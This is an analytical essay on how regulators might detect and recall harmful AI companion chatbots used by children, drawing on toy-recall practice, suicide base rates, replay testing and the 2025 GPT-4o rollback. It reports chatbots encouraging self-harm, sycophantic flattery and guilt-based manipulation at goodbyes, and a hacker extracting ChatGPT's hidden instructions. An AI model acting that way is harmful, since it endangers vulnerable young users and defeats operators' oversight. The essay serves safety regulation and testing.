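In a 2023 survey of 20,103 American high-school students, 9.5% said they had attempted suicide in the previous 12 months (Verlenden, Fodeman and colleagues, *Mental Health and Suicide Risk Among High School Students and Protective Factors*). The share had fallen by 2025, according to CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), so 9% is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, about 90,000 of a million teenage users would attempt suicide in a year, or roughly 1,700 a week, even if the product had no effect. Deaths are far rarer. At the 2021 rate for ages 14 to 18, which was 9 per 100,000, about 90 of a million users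 would die by suicide in a year.

The estimate of suicide attempts depends heavily on which survey is used. In a federal survey that interviews people at home, the rate of attempts among 12- to 17-year-olds fell slightly between 2021 and 2024, from under 4% (Chatterjee, 2025, *New federal data show a decline in teen suicide*). At 3%, the same million users would account for only 30,000 attempts a year. The home survey also covers younger children, and some teenagers probably say less when a parent is in the next room. A regulator should use one survey consistently, because switching could change how dangerous a product looks by a factor of three.

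When an outcome is common among users, a few reports of it don't show a defect, but harm caused by the product is also hard to detect. If the operator of this app received 40 reports of suicide attempts in a year, the number alone would not be evidence against the product. But if the product raised the rate by a twentieth, it would cause 4,500 extra attempts a year, which would be very hard to detect among the other 90,000. National trends wouldn't reveal them either. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* reports that suicidal thoughts and attempts fell among people aged 12 to 25 between 2021 and 2025, while chatbots spread. This is some evidence against a very large effect across the whole population, but a particular app could still be harming its users while other things improved.

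The base rate also differs between groups. In the 2023 survey, 12.6% of girls and 6.4% of boys had attempted suicide. The figures were 19.7% for lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students and 6.0% for heterosexual students. If an app's users went from half girls to four-fifths girls, the expected rate of suicide attempts among them would rise by about a fifth, even if the software did not change.

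### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

A product is often easier to compare with its own earlier version than with the whole population. In an invented example, an operator replaces version A of its companion app with version B, and the regulator counts reports of serious self-harm. One user-week is one person using the app during one week.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious self-harm | 8 | 24 |
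| User-weeks | 4 million | 3 million |
| Reports per million user-weeks | 2 | 8 |

The rate ratio is 8 divided by 2, or 4. The standard error of its logarithm is the square root of 1/8 + 1/24, or about 0.41. The 95% interval for the ratio is therefore about 1.8 to 8.9, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide between two equally safe versions.

The precision depends on the number of reports, not the number of users. If the regulator had looked earlier and found two reports in a million user-weeks against six in 750,000, the ratio would also have been 4, but the interval would have run from about 0.8 to 20, which is compatible with no difference. Waiting for more reports would narrow the interval, but more children would be hurt in the meantime. Frequent checking, however, produces false alarms. A regulator that compared 200 pairs of equally safe versions in a year would see a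 rise that passes this test about five times.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for changes in how often families report incidents. Suppose both versions lead to 20 incidents per million user-weeks, with 80 incidents under version A and 60 under version B. If families report 10% of the incidents under version A, the regulator receives 8 reports. If a lawsuit makes the news in the week version B comes out and families start to report 40%, the regulator receives 24. The rate of reported incidents is then 4 times as high under version B, although the product is no more dangerous. Reports of deaths in the Rock 'n Play sleeper also multiplied after its recall made the news.

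A change in who uses the app can have the same effect. If nearly all serious self-harm happened among users who already had severe depression, and their share of the app's users rose from 2% to 8%, the rate would quadruple. Their share might rise this way if a mental health forum recommended the app's new "listener" character. A shift from boys to girls would have far too small an effect to explain a ratio of 4, so the regulator can rule out some explanations with ordinary survey data.

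The regulator can easily check whether complaints about billing also quadrupled, which would make publicity a likely explanation. If they stayed flat while the operator's software found four times as many dangerous replies per conversation about self-harm, the product has probably changed. Harm that builds up slowly needs a further check, because a girl who is hurt in her first week on version B may have spent five months on version A. The regulator should look at how long each child had used each version, not just which one was running on the day of the incident.

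The best comparison is between users randomly chosen to receive an update and users who did not receive it. Many software companies already make this comparison for commercial reasons. Publicity and changes in the mix of users affect both groups about equally, so an incident rate four times as high in the group with the update would be strong evidence against it. Where a company has released an update in this way, the regulator should ask for the results before anything else. But no regulator should ask a company to expose children to a version it suspects is dangerous.

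### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Outsiders rarely have numbers like these. For example, the 1,331 press reports that Jiao and colleagues coded do not include a count of users. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use public data even when such numbers are missing.

They start with a question in four parts: who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate the total harm and the total exposure, meaning the opportunities for that harm to occur, for two consecutive periods. They use direct measurements if there are any. If not, they combine partial sources, and if that isn't possible, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the range is wider than a hundredfold, they give no answer. In simplified form, the results fall into four categories.

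| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

They tried the method on conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They estimated exposure by applying OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal conversations to all chatbots, and harm from the company's published tests of successive models.

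| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Bad responses increased, but use increased faster, so the researchers classify the trend as mitigating. To account for uncertainty, they drew many random values around each estimate. Of these draws, 59% were mitigating, 10% were escalating, and the rest could not be classified.

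Raw incident counts would have given a very different result. The same team searched the AI Incident Database and counted two harms in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each described a large number of conversations or characters, so dividing one total by the other would wrongly suggest that harm had grown 5,000-fold.

The shares of 60% and 33% are probably much too high for ordinary use, because OpenAI tested conversations it chose for their difficulty. The fall between the two years is more believable than either figure, provided the tests were equally hard. Mengesha and colleagues point out that applying ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot and age group may hide differences, and that character apps are popular with teenagers. Yearly totals would also hide a filter failure that lasted one weekend. A product in the "mitigating" category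 can still be defective, since 4 million bad responses is a lot.

The framework would be more useful to a regulator that applied it to one operator, using that operator's own records. The regulator might count how many users aged 13 to 17 raised the subject of self-harm each week, and how many of the replies they received encouraged it. Having both counts would remove most of the guesswork.

### Replaying the conversation

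Reports and rates can show that something is wrong, but an investigator also needs to see the product fail. For a crib, that means testing another of the same model. To test a chatbot, the investigator restores every layer of the version the child used, enters the saved conversation up to the disputed reply, and generates a new reply many times, because a single reply could be a fluke.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 replays on version B produce a reply that encourages self-harm, against 15 of 1,000 on version A. This would be very strong evidence that version B behaves worse in that situation, and neither publicity nor a change of users could explain it. The investigator can then restore version A's layers one at a time. If version B produces only about 15 bad replies per 1,000 when run with version A's hidden instructions, the new instructions are the likely cause.

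Replays that produce no bad replies are less informative. If none of 1,000 replays goes wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is a lot of bad replies for a popular service. A replay also keeps the child's messages the same, although she would have written something different if the chatbot had answered differently earlier. Replays are therefore a good way to test a single reply but a poor way to test how a relationship develops over two months. They are also impossible if nobody kept the version, or if an operator rents its model and the developer has retired it.

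### Testing with simulated children

To find harms that develop slowly, investigators can open accounts as invented children and talk to the chatbot over days or weeks. Bernstein cites one such test of Character.AI, *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours and recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes.

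The test showed that a child's account gave little protection. It didn't show how often real children have such conversations, because the testers chose the characters and could steer the conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a more repeatable test in 2025. It repeatedly sent OpenAI's model 60 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and drugs, and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. But it used the API, which is meant for software developers and lacks some of the safeguards that a teenager would meet in the ChatGPT app.

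A regulator should test through the same app a child would use, on ordinary phones, so that the operator can't recognise the account and treat it differently. Child psychologists should write the scripts beforehand, and raters should not know which product or version produced the replies. Running the same scripts on a rival product also helps show whether a bad reply points to a defect in one app or is common to all chatbots and calls for a general rule. Another language model could play the child, which would make it cheap to run thousands of long conversations, but it may not write much like a real thirteen-year-old.

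### What company documents can add

Internal documents can show whether a company knew of a safer design. Injury reports could not have revealed that Fisher-Price's safety committee had objected to the Rock 'n Play before it went on sale. The CPSC expects companies to study their safety-related design changes for signs of a defect. For a chatbot, that would mean studying the notes that explain why engineers rewrote an instruction or adjusted a filter.

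The most valuable records are probably the company's own experiments. An operator may have tested a less flattering character, found that users were less distressed but spent 6% less time in the app, and dropped the new character. Such a record would be direct evidence of whether the flattery is an avoidable hazard, like a kite's electrically conductive material, or necessary to the product, like a knife's sharp edge. An employee's email expressing concern is much weaker evidence, because someone at any large company has worried about nearly everything, and lawyers suing the company will quote the most alarming sentence.

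### What studies of young people have found

Research on whether chatbots harm children in general could make a set of reports more or less believable, but little of the existing research can show cause and effect for anyone under 18.

In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. The share who were dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted dependence in the second, but dependence in the first did not predict later mental health problems. This suggests that the link is due more to troubled teenagers turning to AI than to AI harming their mental health. But the study covered AI technologies in general, so its findings may have little bearing on today's companion apps.

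In *I Am Here for You* (2025), Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot conversation about an everyday problem. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, and in the other it made clear that it was a machine. The children who preferred the friendly version reported more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and peers. The children only read the conversations, so the experiment couldn't measure the effects of using such a chatbot. But it adds support to the suspicion that the warmest apps attract children who already have a higher base rate of harm.

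The largest controlled trial involved adults. Phang and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different versions of ChatGPT, with or without a voice, and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Bernstein cites this work when she argues that heavy use "increases loneliness", but the trial doesn't establish that, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and not the amount of use. Lonelier people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

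The evidence of benefit has similar gaps. The finding that Replika had halted some users' suicidal thoughts comes from a survey of about 1,000 student users by Maples and colleagues (2024). The survey had no comparison group, and people the app had harmed may have already stopped using it.

Studies of single features are more convincing. De Freitas and colleagues, also in Bernstein's notes, found that many of companion apps' replies to a user's goodbye used guilt or emotional pressure. In experiments with adults, they then assigned such farewells at random, and some led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages. Because the assignment was random, the difference can be attributed to the farewells. The experiments measured time in the app, not injury, but a regulator could use the same method to show that a particular feature influences users in a way they didn't choose.

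Together, these studies support neither the claim that companion chatbots harm most children who use them nor the claim that they are safe. A small group could still be seriously harmed, and an average across 1,000 people would hardly show it. Replays and version comparisons of a product are therefore better evidence for a decision about that product than the general literature.

### How much proof each measure needs

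The amount of proof a regulator needs before acting should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the regulator could undo it. A regulator would always act too late if it waited for certainty, but acting on every cluster of reports would also cause harm.

| Measure | Reasonable standard of proof | Cost if the product was safe | Cost of not acting if it was defective |
|---|---|---|---|
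| Public warning | Several credible reports that staff have checked against records | Frightened parents, lost custom, less attention to the next warning | Families can't protect their own children |
| Temporary suspension of a version or feature | A real possibility of serious harm, with support from a second kind of evidence such as replays | Some children lose a source of support for days or weeks | More injuries every week |
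| Permanent withdrawal | Strong evidence of serious harm, and no correction that works | Every user loses the product for good | Harm continues for as long as the product is available |

The version comparison can show why suspending a version may be justified even when it is probably not defective. If version B has 500,000 users a week and the whole difference between the versions is real, version B causes three extra cases of serious self-harm a week, so a two-week suspension would prevent six. Suppose that suspending a harmless version would do as much damage as one such case, for example because some teenagers could no longer talk to it at night. Suspension is then the better choice whenever the chance that version B is defective exceeds one in seven, or about 14%.

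Permanent withdrawal is different because a repair would usually prevent most of the harm. Suppose withdrawing the product would prevent only one more case than repairing it, but would do as much damage as ten cases if the regulator was wrong. The regulator would then need to be about 91% sure. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about how to weigh a lonely child's comfort against another child's injury. But if the regulator wrote down its estimates, others could see where they disagreed.

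American law does not follow this scale closely. The threshold for a company's report is low. But to order a recall, the CPSC generally has to prove at a hearing that its case is more likely true than not, even if the order would be easy to reverse. If a chatbot changes every few weeks, the version in dispute could be replaced before the hearing begins.

Bernstein proposes requiring approval before launch, which would put the burden of proof on companies. There is a good argument for this, because the company holds the records and profits from the product, while families can prove very little. But a company can't prove in a trial that a rare harm never occurs. To show with 95% confidence that serious self-harm occurs less than once per million user-weeks, it would need about 3 million user-weeks without a single case, which would take nearly six years in a trial with 10,000 children.

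A narrower shift in the burden of proof would work better. Once a regulator has credible reports and a worrying comparison or replay, the company could have, say, ten days to show from its own records that publicity or a change of users explains them. If it couldn't, or had deleted the records, the regulator could treat the version as defective in order to suspend it temporarily. The regulator would still have to prove the defect to withdraw the version permanently.

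## Recalling a physical product and reaching its owners

Once a company agrees to correct a product, it has to deal with units in warehouses, shops and homes. Companies usually clear warehouses and shops quite well but do much worse with homes. In figures the CPSC presented in 2017, companies had corrected only about 6% of the recalled units that consumers owned.

### The corrective action plan

The company writes a corrective action plan and negotiates it with CPSC staff. At a public meeting transcribed in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), staff said the plan usually covers the hazard, its cause, the remedy and the notices, and commits the company to accept monitoring and provide information such as customer lists.

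The company tells shops first. They set their stock aside and block sales of the product at the till and online. They can also help identify buyers through store credit cards and extended warranties. The company then emails, writes to or phones the buyers it knows about. It rarely knows all of them, so it and the agency also issue a joint news release.

A company that can reach nearly every buyer directly may use a "recall alert" instead, which gets much less publicity. Walt Sanders, who used to work at the CPSC, told the workshop about a 2004 recall of bicycle frames that cost $8,000 each. The maker feared for its brand and agreed to the recall only because the agency accepted direct notice to all 425 buyers in place of a big press release.

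Some corrections never become public recalls. Carol Cave, then deputy head of compliance, said that only 46% of reported cases led to a recall or a recall alert. In some of the others, the risk was too small to require a public notice, and the company agreed to a correction without one.

### What Fast Track trades away

The CPSC introduced Fast Track in August 1995, according to its *Recall Handbook*. As in the Boo Bunnie case, a company that acts quickly avoids a preliminary determination. According to the law firm Mintz (2015), many companies simply want a faster recall, while some want to avoid the determination for product liability reasons. A family suing over an injury could quote the determination as the agency's view that the product was dangerous.

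Sales end earlier, but parents get no official judgement of what went wrong. That is a good trade-off for a cheap toy with a full refund. It is less good if the company plans to repair the product and keep selling it, although staff require test results for any repair or replacement.

The workshop data showed higher correction rates in Fast Track cases than in cases where staff had made a preliminary determination. Companies that volunteer are probably more cooperative to begin with, so the difference doesn't prove that Fast Track works better. But Cave described the products in the preliminary determination cases as higher-risk, so correction rates were lower for the products that most needed correcting.

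### Refund, replacement or repair

A refund is usually the quickest and simplest remedy for a family. CPSC staff generally want the company to refund the full price and pay for the product's return. A replacement must have comparable features, and staff check its test reports and any incidents involving it, because it could introduce a new hazard. A repair must be easy enough for an ordinary owner to do, and the company has to supply any special tools.

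Owners responded best when they could choose between remedies. Cave also thought the response to repairs might mean people wanted to keep what they had bought. However, the agency knew only how many owners had asked for a repair kit, not how many had fitted it.

Even a free remedy can require work from parents. Under CPSC's *Costway Recalls Convertible High Chairs Due to Risk of Serious Injury*, from October 2026, parents provide a receipt or photograph and return the chair with a prepaid label. Costway ships the new chair only after it receives the old one, so families with one high chair have to manage without it for a while, and some will keep using the dangerous one instead.

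In CPSC's *Montessori Baby Toy Sets Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury*, the remedy is a partial refund of $5.40 for a pull-string teether. To get it, parents must cut all the silicone strings, write "DESTROYED" on the toy and email a photograph. Having parents destroy the toy saves the cost of posting it back and prevents resale. But many parents will just throw a toy like this away, which protects the child equally well.

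### When the company refuses

If a company won't agree to a recall, the CPSC can publish a warning that names the product, as it did in 2026 with Pvauert infant walkers. The Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025) counts 63 such warnings in 2024, up from 38 in 2023, compared with 305 recalls. The agency issued six of the 2024 warnings after receiving reports of 10 deaths and 31 injuries in total.

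A warning is quick and can push a company into a recall, as it did with Peloton's treadmill. But if the company still refuses, owners get much less help than they would from a recall. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, that the company doesn't publicise the warning or contact its customers, and that nobody offers them a refund.

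The CPSC rarely goes on to the hearing it needs to force a recall. A law firm quoted in the 2025 PIRG report counted only four administrative complaints, the first step towards such a hearing, in ten years. One of them, filed in 2021, began the Amazon case over children's sleepwear and other goods. The CPSC issued its final order in that case in January 2025, then suspended it at Amazon's request, and the order was still on hold in November 2025.

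A two-year-old whose parents bought the sleepwear in 2021 would have outgrown it long before the order. Part of the delay came from an unusual dispute over whether Amazon counted as a distributor, so a case against an ordinary toymaker might go faster. But a company willing to fight the case can still keep a remedy from families for most of the time a small child uses a product.

In October 2025 Senator Rick Scott introduced a bill that would let the CPSC order recalls of hazardous products from Chinese companies that don't respond. Acting Chairman Feldman welcomed the idea. An order would still be hard to enforce against a seller with no American office or assets, and the bill wouldn't cover the American marketplaces that carry many of these goods.

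### How many products companies correct

The 2017 figures come from 865 closed cases involving suspected defects. Staff divided the number of units companies reported as corrected by the number distributed. Cave gave the period as fiscal years 2013 to 2016, but *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives 2014 to 2016 for the same cases.

| Group of products | Share corrected |
|---|---|
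| All units, including those in warehouses and shops | 65% |
| Units owned by consumers | About 6% |
| Consumer units priced under $20 | 4% |
| Consumer units priced at $10,000 or more | About 32% |
| Consumer units, recall announced by press release | 6% |
| Consumer units, nearly all buyers contacted directly | About 50% |

The overall correction rate of 65% is a poor measure of children's safety at home. If only about a third of the units had been sold, companies could reach 65% by correcting 95% of the units in warehouses and shops and 6% of those in homes. A company could therefore report a high rate mainly because much of its stock was unsold.

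The gap between 6% and 50% is the best evidence for direct notice, but differences between the products probably explain some of it. Two of the recalls covered personal emergency transmitters, with roughly 200,000 consumer units each. The makers had contact details for the owners, who had an obvious reason to want a working device. A recall of a cheap plastic toy would probably do worse, even if every buyer got an email.

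People at the workshop also disagreed about the measure. Charles Samuels, a lawyer at Mintz, called it simply wrong because it counts products that people threw away years ago as failures. He wanted the agency to estimate how many were still in use. Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, a child-safety charity, replied that the data left out cases that were still open, which were likely to include the least successful recalls. Her group's *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017) repeats the point. Both objections are reasonable, but the first suggests that the measure understates the success of recalls, and the second that it overstates it.

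A representative of the retailer Target suggested judging a recall by whether more incidents followed. Cowles answered that a child can die five or ten years after a recall that looked successful, and that some recalls begin before anyone has been hurt. In three of the 865 cases, people died after the announcement. The correction rate is still worth collecting, but it should be combined with injury data and a survey of owners. GAO also criticised the agency's reliance on the correction rate alone, and found that only 61% of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their monthly progress reports.

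Newer figures for children's products look better. Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024) examined products recalled in 2022 and found an average correction rate of 22% among consumers. The report gives the average for all units as 46% in one place and 43% in another. The charity asked for records on 96 recalls, but only 34 sets were complete enough to use. Companies used section 6(b) to block the release of another 23.

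The rise from 6% to 22% is not good evidence that recalls have improved. The 2017 figures seem to pool all units, because one recall of 1.6 million products pulled down the rate for its whole price group. Kids In Danger appears to have averaged the rates of separate recalls, so a very small recall could count as much as a huge one. The missing recalls were also much larger. For example, the public could see 17 months of reports on 84 baby mirrors, but none on 2.2 million MamaRoo baby rockers.

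### An example with 100,000 toys

Suppose that families have bought 100,000 units of a toy before its recall. The table applies the reported consumer rates to them.

| Consumer rate used | Units corrected | Units not accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, products under $20 | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| 6%, all products in the 2017 data | 6,000 | 94,000 |
| 22%, children's products recalled in 2022 | 22,000 | 78,000 |
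| 50%, direct notice | 50,000 | 50,000 |

At the 2017 rate of 6%, up to 94,000 of the 100,000 toys remain in homes. The true number is lower because some families will have thrown the toy away. If families discarded 40,000 before the recall and another 10,000 after hearing about it, 44,000 would remain. The recall would then have dealt with 16,000 of the 60,000 toys still in use, or about 27%. That is much better than 6%, but tens of thousands of children would still have access to the hazard.

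### Why so few owners respond

The company often doesn't know who has the product. Someone may have paid cash, bought it as a gift or passed it on to a cousin. Registration would help, but it takes a little effort for a benefit parents will probably never need. Williams lists ways to make it easier, such as a question at the checkout, a QR code or a photograph sent by text message. Companies could encourage more parents to register by promising not to use their details for advertising.

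Even if the first buyer registered a product, the registration doesn't identify anyone who later buys it second-hand. Deseret News (2026) noted in advice to parents that used goods can circulate for years after a recall. Linda Ginzel and Boaz Keysar founded Kids In Danger in 1998 after their 16-month-old son, Danny, died in a portable crib that had already been recalled.

A product's low value is another reason, as the 4% rate for products under $20 suggests. Some companies add a gift card or store credit to the normal remedy, and CPSC staff said this had raised participation. At the workshop, industry representatives also blamed "recall fatigue" and wanted less publicity for minor hazards. Ranking recalls by danger seems sensible, but publicizing a hazard less is unlikely to reach more of its owners.

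Many sellers are also abroad. In the first half of 2025, the CPSC issued 498 notices of violation for toys, and 89% of those with a known country of origin involved China. A seller that ignores the agency's emails won't contact its buyers either. The marketplace where it sold the toy may be the only company with the buyers' addresses.

### Recalled toys still on sale

Selling a recalled product, new or used, is illegal in the United States, even at a garage sale. In August 2025, Murray and colleagues picked three toys recalled earlier that year and took less than half an hour to find and buy one of each online.

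One of the three products was a Cra-Z-Art jewellery kit, listed on eBay, with a resin that can irritate the skin, eyes and lungs. Cra-Z-Art had recalled about 224,100 of the kits nearly five months earlier. The other two, PlayTab tiles and Tegu floating stackers, contained magnets that could come loose. If a child swallows several strong magnets, they can pull together inside the body and perforate the intestines. Tegu had announced its recall only three weeks earlier, but a shop can block a product on the day it receives the notice.

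Three purchases are too few to show how common such listings are, although the same group bought more than 30 recalled toys in 2022. A search for the product's name was enough to find each of the three. In March 2025, one employee was still getting automatic emails about new listings for a stuffed duck recalled in 2022. A marketplace that can match new listings to a saved search could use the same software to block listings for recalled products.

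The CPSC has fined ordinary retailers such as Home Depot and Best Buy for selling recalled goods. Marketplaces are harder to penalise because they often don't fit the law's definitions of a manufacturer, distributor or retailer. They may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Feldman said that most major platforms remove listings when asked, but by then a family may already have bought the toy.

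### Which lessons apply beyond physical goods

Direct notice, a remedy that takes little effort, and an up-to-date list of owners would help in recalling almost any product. So would naming the product in terms owners recognize. CPSC staff advise a company to recall "the furnace" rather than a component inside it, because owners don't know which components they have. Similarly, parents may know which app their child uses but not which language model runs it.

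Return postage, unsold stock, proof of destruction and resale are issues in recalling a physical product, but they don't arise for a chatbot that runs on the operator's servers. The operator may also have an email address for every account, though the address may belong to the child, and people who use the service without an account leave no address.

A talking toy has some of both sets of problems. Parents often connect it to the internet through an app, which can let the maker contact them without a registration card. If they later sell the toy, the new owner may have to set it up again, so the maker could learn who has it now. A crib maker doesn't get this information when a crib is resold. But if the toy's hazard is a loose magnet or a battery that overheats, the family still has to stop using it and send it back or destroy it.

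## Rolling back or withdrawing a conversational AI system

The operator of a hosted chatbot can correct it for every user at once, without asking them to return anything, as a toy recall often must. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company replaced a faulty version of ChatGPT in about a day in April 2025, when 500 million people used the service each week. But some users may be attached to what the company removes, and the company can make the change without telling anyone.

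### Seven measures, from a filter to a cut-off

The table lists the main measures from mildest to strongest. The times for giving new instructions and for returning to an earlier model come from the OpenAI case, and the others are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Whom it reaches | What it breaks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or stricter filter | Minutes to hours | Everyone whose messages pass through it | Harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones | Misses unusual wording and harm that builds up slowly |
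| New hidden instructions | Hours | Everyone using that app | The chatbot's tone, and sometimes unrelated answers | The model may not follow them, especially in a long conversation |
| Feature switched off for minors | Hours to weeks | Users the operator believes are under 18 | Ordinary use by children who were doing fine | Wrong ages; children move to another app |
| Return to an earlier model (rollback) | About a day | Everyone using that service | Improvements made since | Brings back the earlier model's faults |
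| Retraining | Weeks to months | Everyone who gets the new model | The personality users knew | Introduces new faults |
| Suspension of the whole service | Minutes to hours | All users, including adults | Everything, including conversations that helped | Distress; users move to a less careful service |
| Cutting off a toy maker's access to the model | Minutes | Every toy that depends on it | The toy's conversation, and perhaps the whole toy | The toy maker rents another model |

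A filter is quick to add because it sits outside the model. If a chatbot begins to encourage fasting, an engineer can block such replies and show a helpline number instead. The same filter may also block the reply to a girl who asks what to say to a friend with anorexia.

Unlike a filter, new hidden instructions can change the chatbot's manner. For example, an operator might add a line that forbids praise for dangerous plans. But the model processes that line along with everything else in the conversation, so the line may have little effect after 200 messages of affectionate role play.

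A rollback replaces the model's parameters with those of an earlier version, so the operator must have kept the old parameters and have enough computers ready to run them. A companion app that rents its model can go back only if the model's developer still offers the earlier version. Retraining avoids the old version's faults but takes much longer, and it can change behaviour that nobody thought to test.

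A model's developer can cut off a toy company by cancelling the key that the company's software uses to reach the model, as OpenAI did in November 2025 to the maker of the Kumma teddy bear. All the company's toys that use the model then stop talking, including those that never said anything wrong. The toy company can rent a different model within days, possibly a worse one.

An operator will often need to take several of these measures in turn, starting with a quick one that reduces the harm while engineers prepare a better one.

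### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During training, software scores the model's replies using several measures called reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring replies. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor replies that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

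OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. The model did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. It had no test for sycophancy before release, although staff had discussed the risk. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the good results from users.

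The trial compared two versions, as a regulator would want, but it measured whether people liked the replies, and people like flattery. A company can miss a hazard even in a well-designed experiment if it measures the wrong outcome.

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about feeling hungry and dizzy, ChatGPT wrote some, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg. The company watched the feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the hidden instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, partly to avoid causing new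 faults. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, The Decoder (2025) reported.

This was very fast for a product recall, but a popular chatbot can do a lot of harm in four days. At the 0.15% rate OpenAI later estimated, about 750,000 people a week would have had conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of them got a worse answer because of the update.

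OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. These changes are sensible, but the company itself decides whether it has kept to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), pointed out that the company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had released a model that broke one of its own rules, so adding more rules without testing for them would not help much.

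### Naming the version and choosing its replacement

A chatbot can change completely under the same name, whereas a redesigned toy gets a new model number. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it admits that its release notes contained too little about what had changed. A public notice recalling "GPT-4o" would therefore not have identified the faulty version.

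Even the date of a conversation may not identify which version a user had. During those few days in April, a user could have had the old model, the new model with its original instructions, the new model with the instructions revised on Sunday night, or the old model again. On Tuesday, two classmates could have had different versions because one had a paid account. An investigator would need the time of the conversation and the type of account.

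The simplest solution is a version number that covers every layer of the product and changes whenever the operator edits any of them. The number should appear somewhere in the app and in any exported conversation. Without one, outsiders have to find other ways to work out what changed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden instructions before and after the reversal, then compared them to look for the cause. OpenAI said the main fault was in the training, which he couldn't have discovered by comparing instructions.

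The earlier version may also be unsafe. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update, and his parents blame GPT-4o in their lawsuit. OpenAI's rollback may have returned everyone to the version he had been using, or one very like it. The rollback may still have been right, since the newer version was clearly more sycophantic. But a regulator that orders a return to an earlier version should first check the complaints about it and run the same replays on both versions. If both fail, the regulator should switch off the dangerous feature while the operator retrains the model.

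### Character.AI's restriction for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that by November 25 it would withdraw its main feature, open-ended chat with its characters, from everyone it believed to be under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's plan to limit minors to two hours of chat a day at first and reduce the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams. They could also read their earlier chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction as in force from November 25.

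The company cited questions from regulators and the press about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. This was an unusual reason for a product withdrawal because it didn't identify a faulty version or a failed filter. If the feature itself is the hazard, a filter or a rollback can't fix it. But a company that names no specific defect doesn't have to show what it has corrected before it brings the feature back.

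The gradual reduction was a good idea because it gave a child who talked to a character for three hours every evening a few weeks to adjust, and gave parents time to notice that something was wrong. But during those four weeks, children were still using a feature that the company had decided was not right for them. A slow withdrawal suits a risk that builds up over months, but not an immediate danger such as characters encouraging self-harm.

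Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the decision a good first step but said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. She also wanted changes to the features that create dependence, including for adults. She isn't neutral, but her concern about the sudden cutoff is notable because she wanted the restriction. One teenager's petition, *Stop character.ai from restricting users under 18*, describes the app as a lifeline during a lonely time. It had 346 signatures, a tiny share of the users affected, so it doesn't show how most of them felt.

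Character.AI's later bankruptcy filing, in October 2026, shows the risk of relying on a company's promise. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. It pointed users to support resources and explained how to export their data. It also said it intended to warn paying subscribers before any change to paid features, but made no similar promise to free users.

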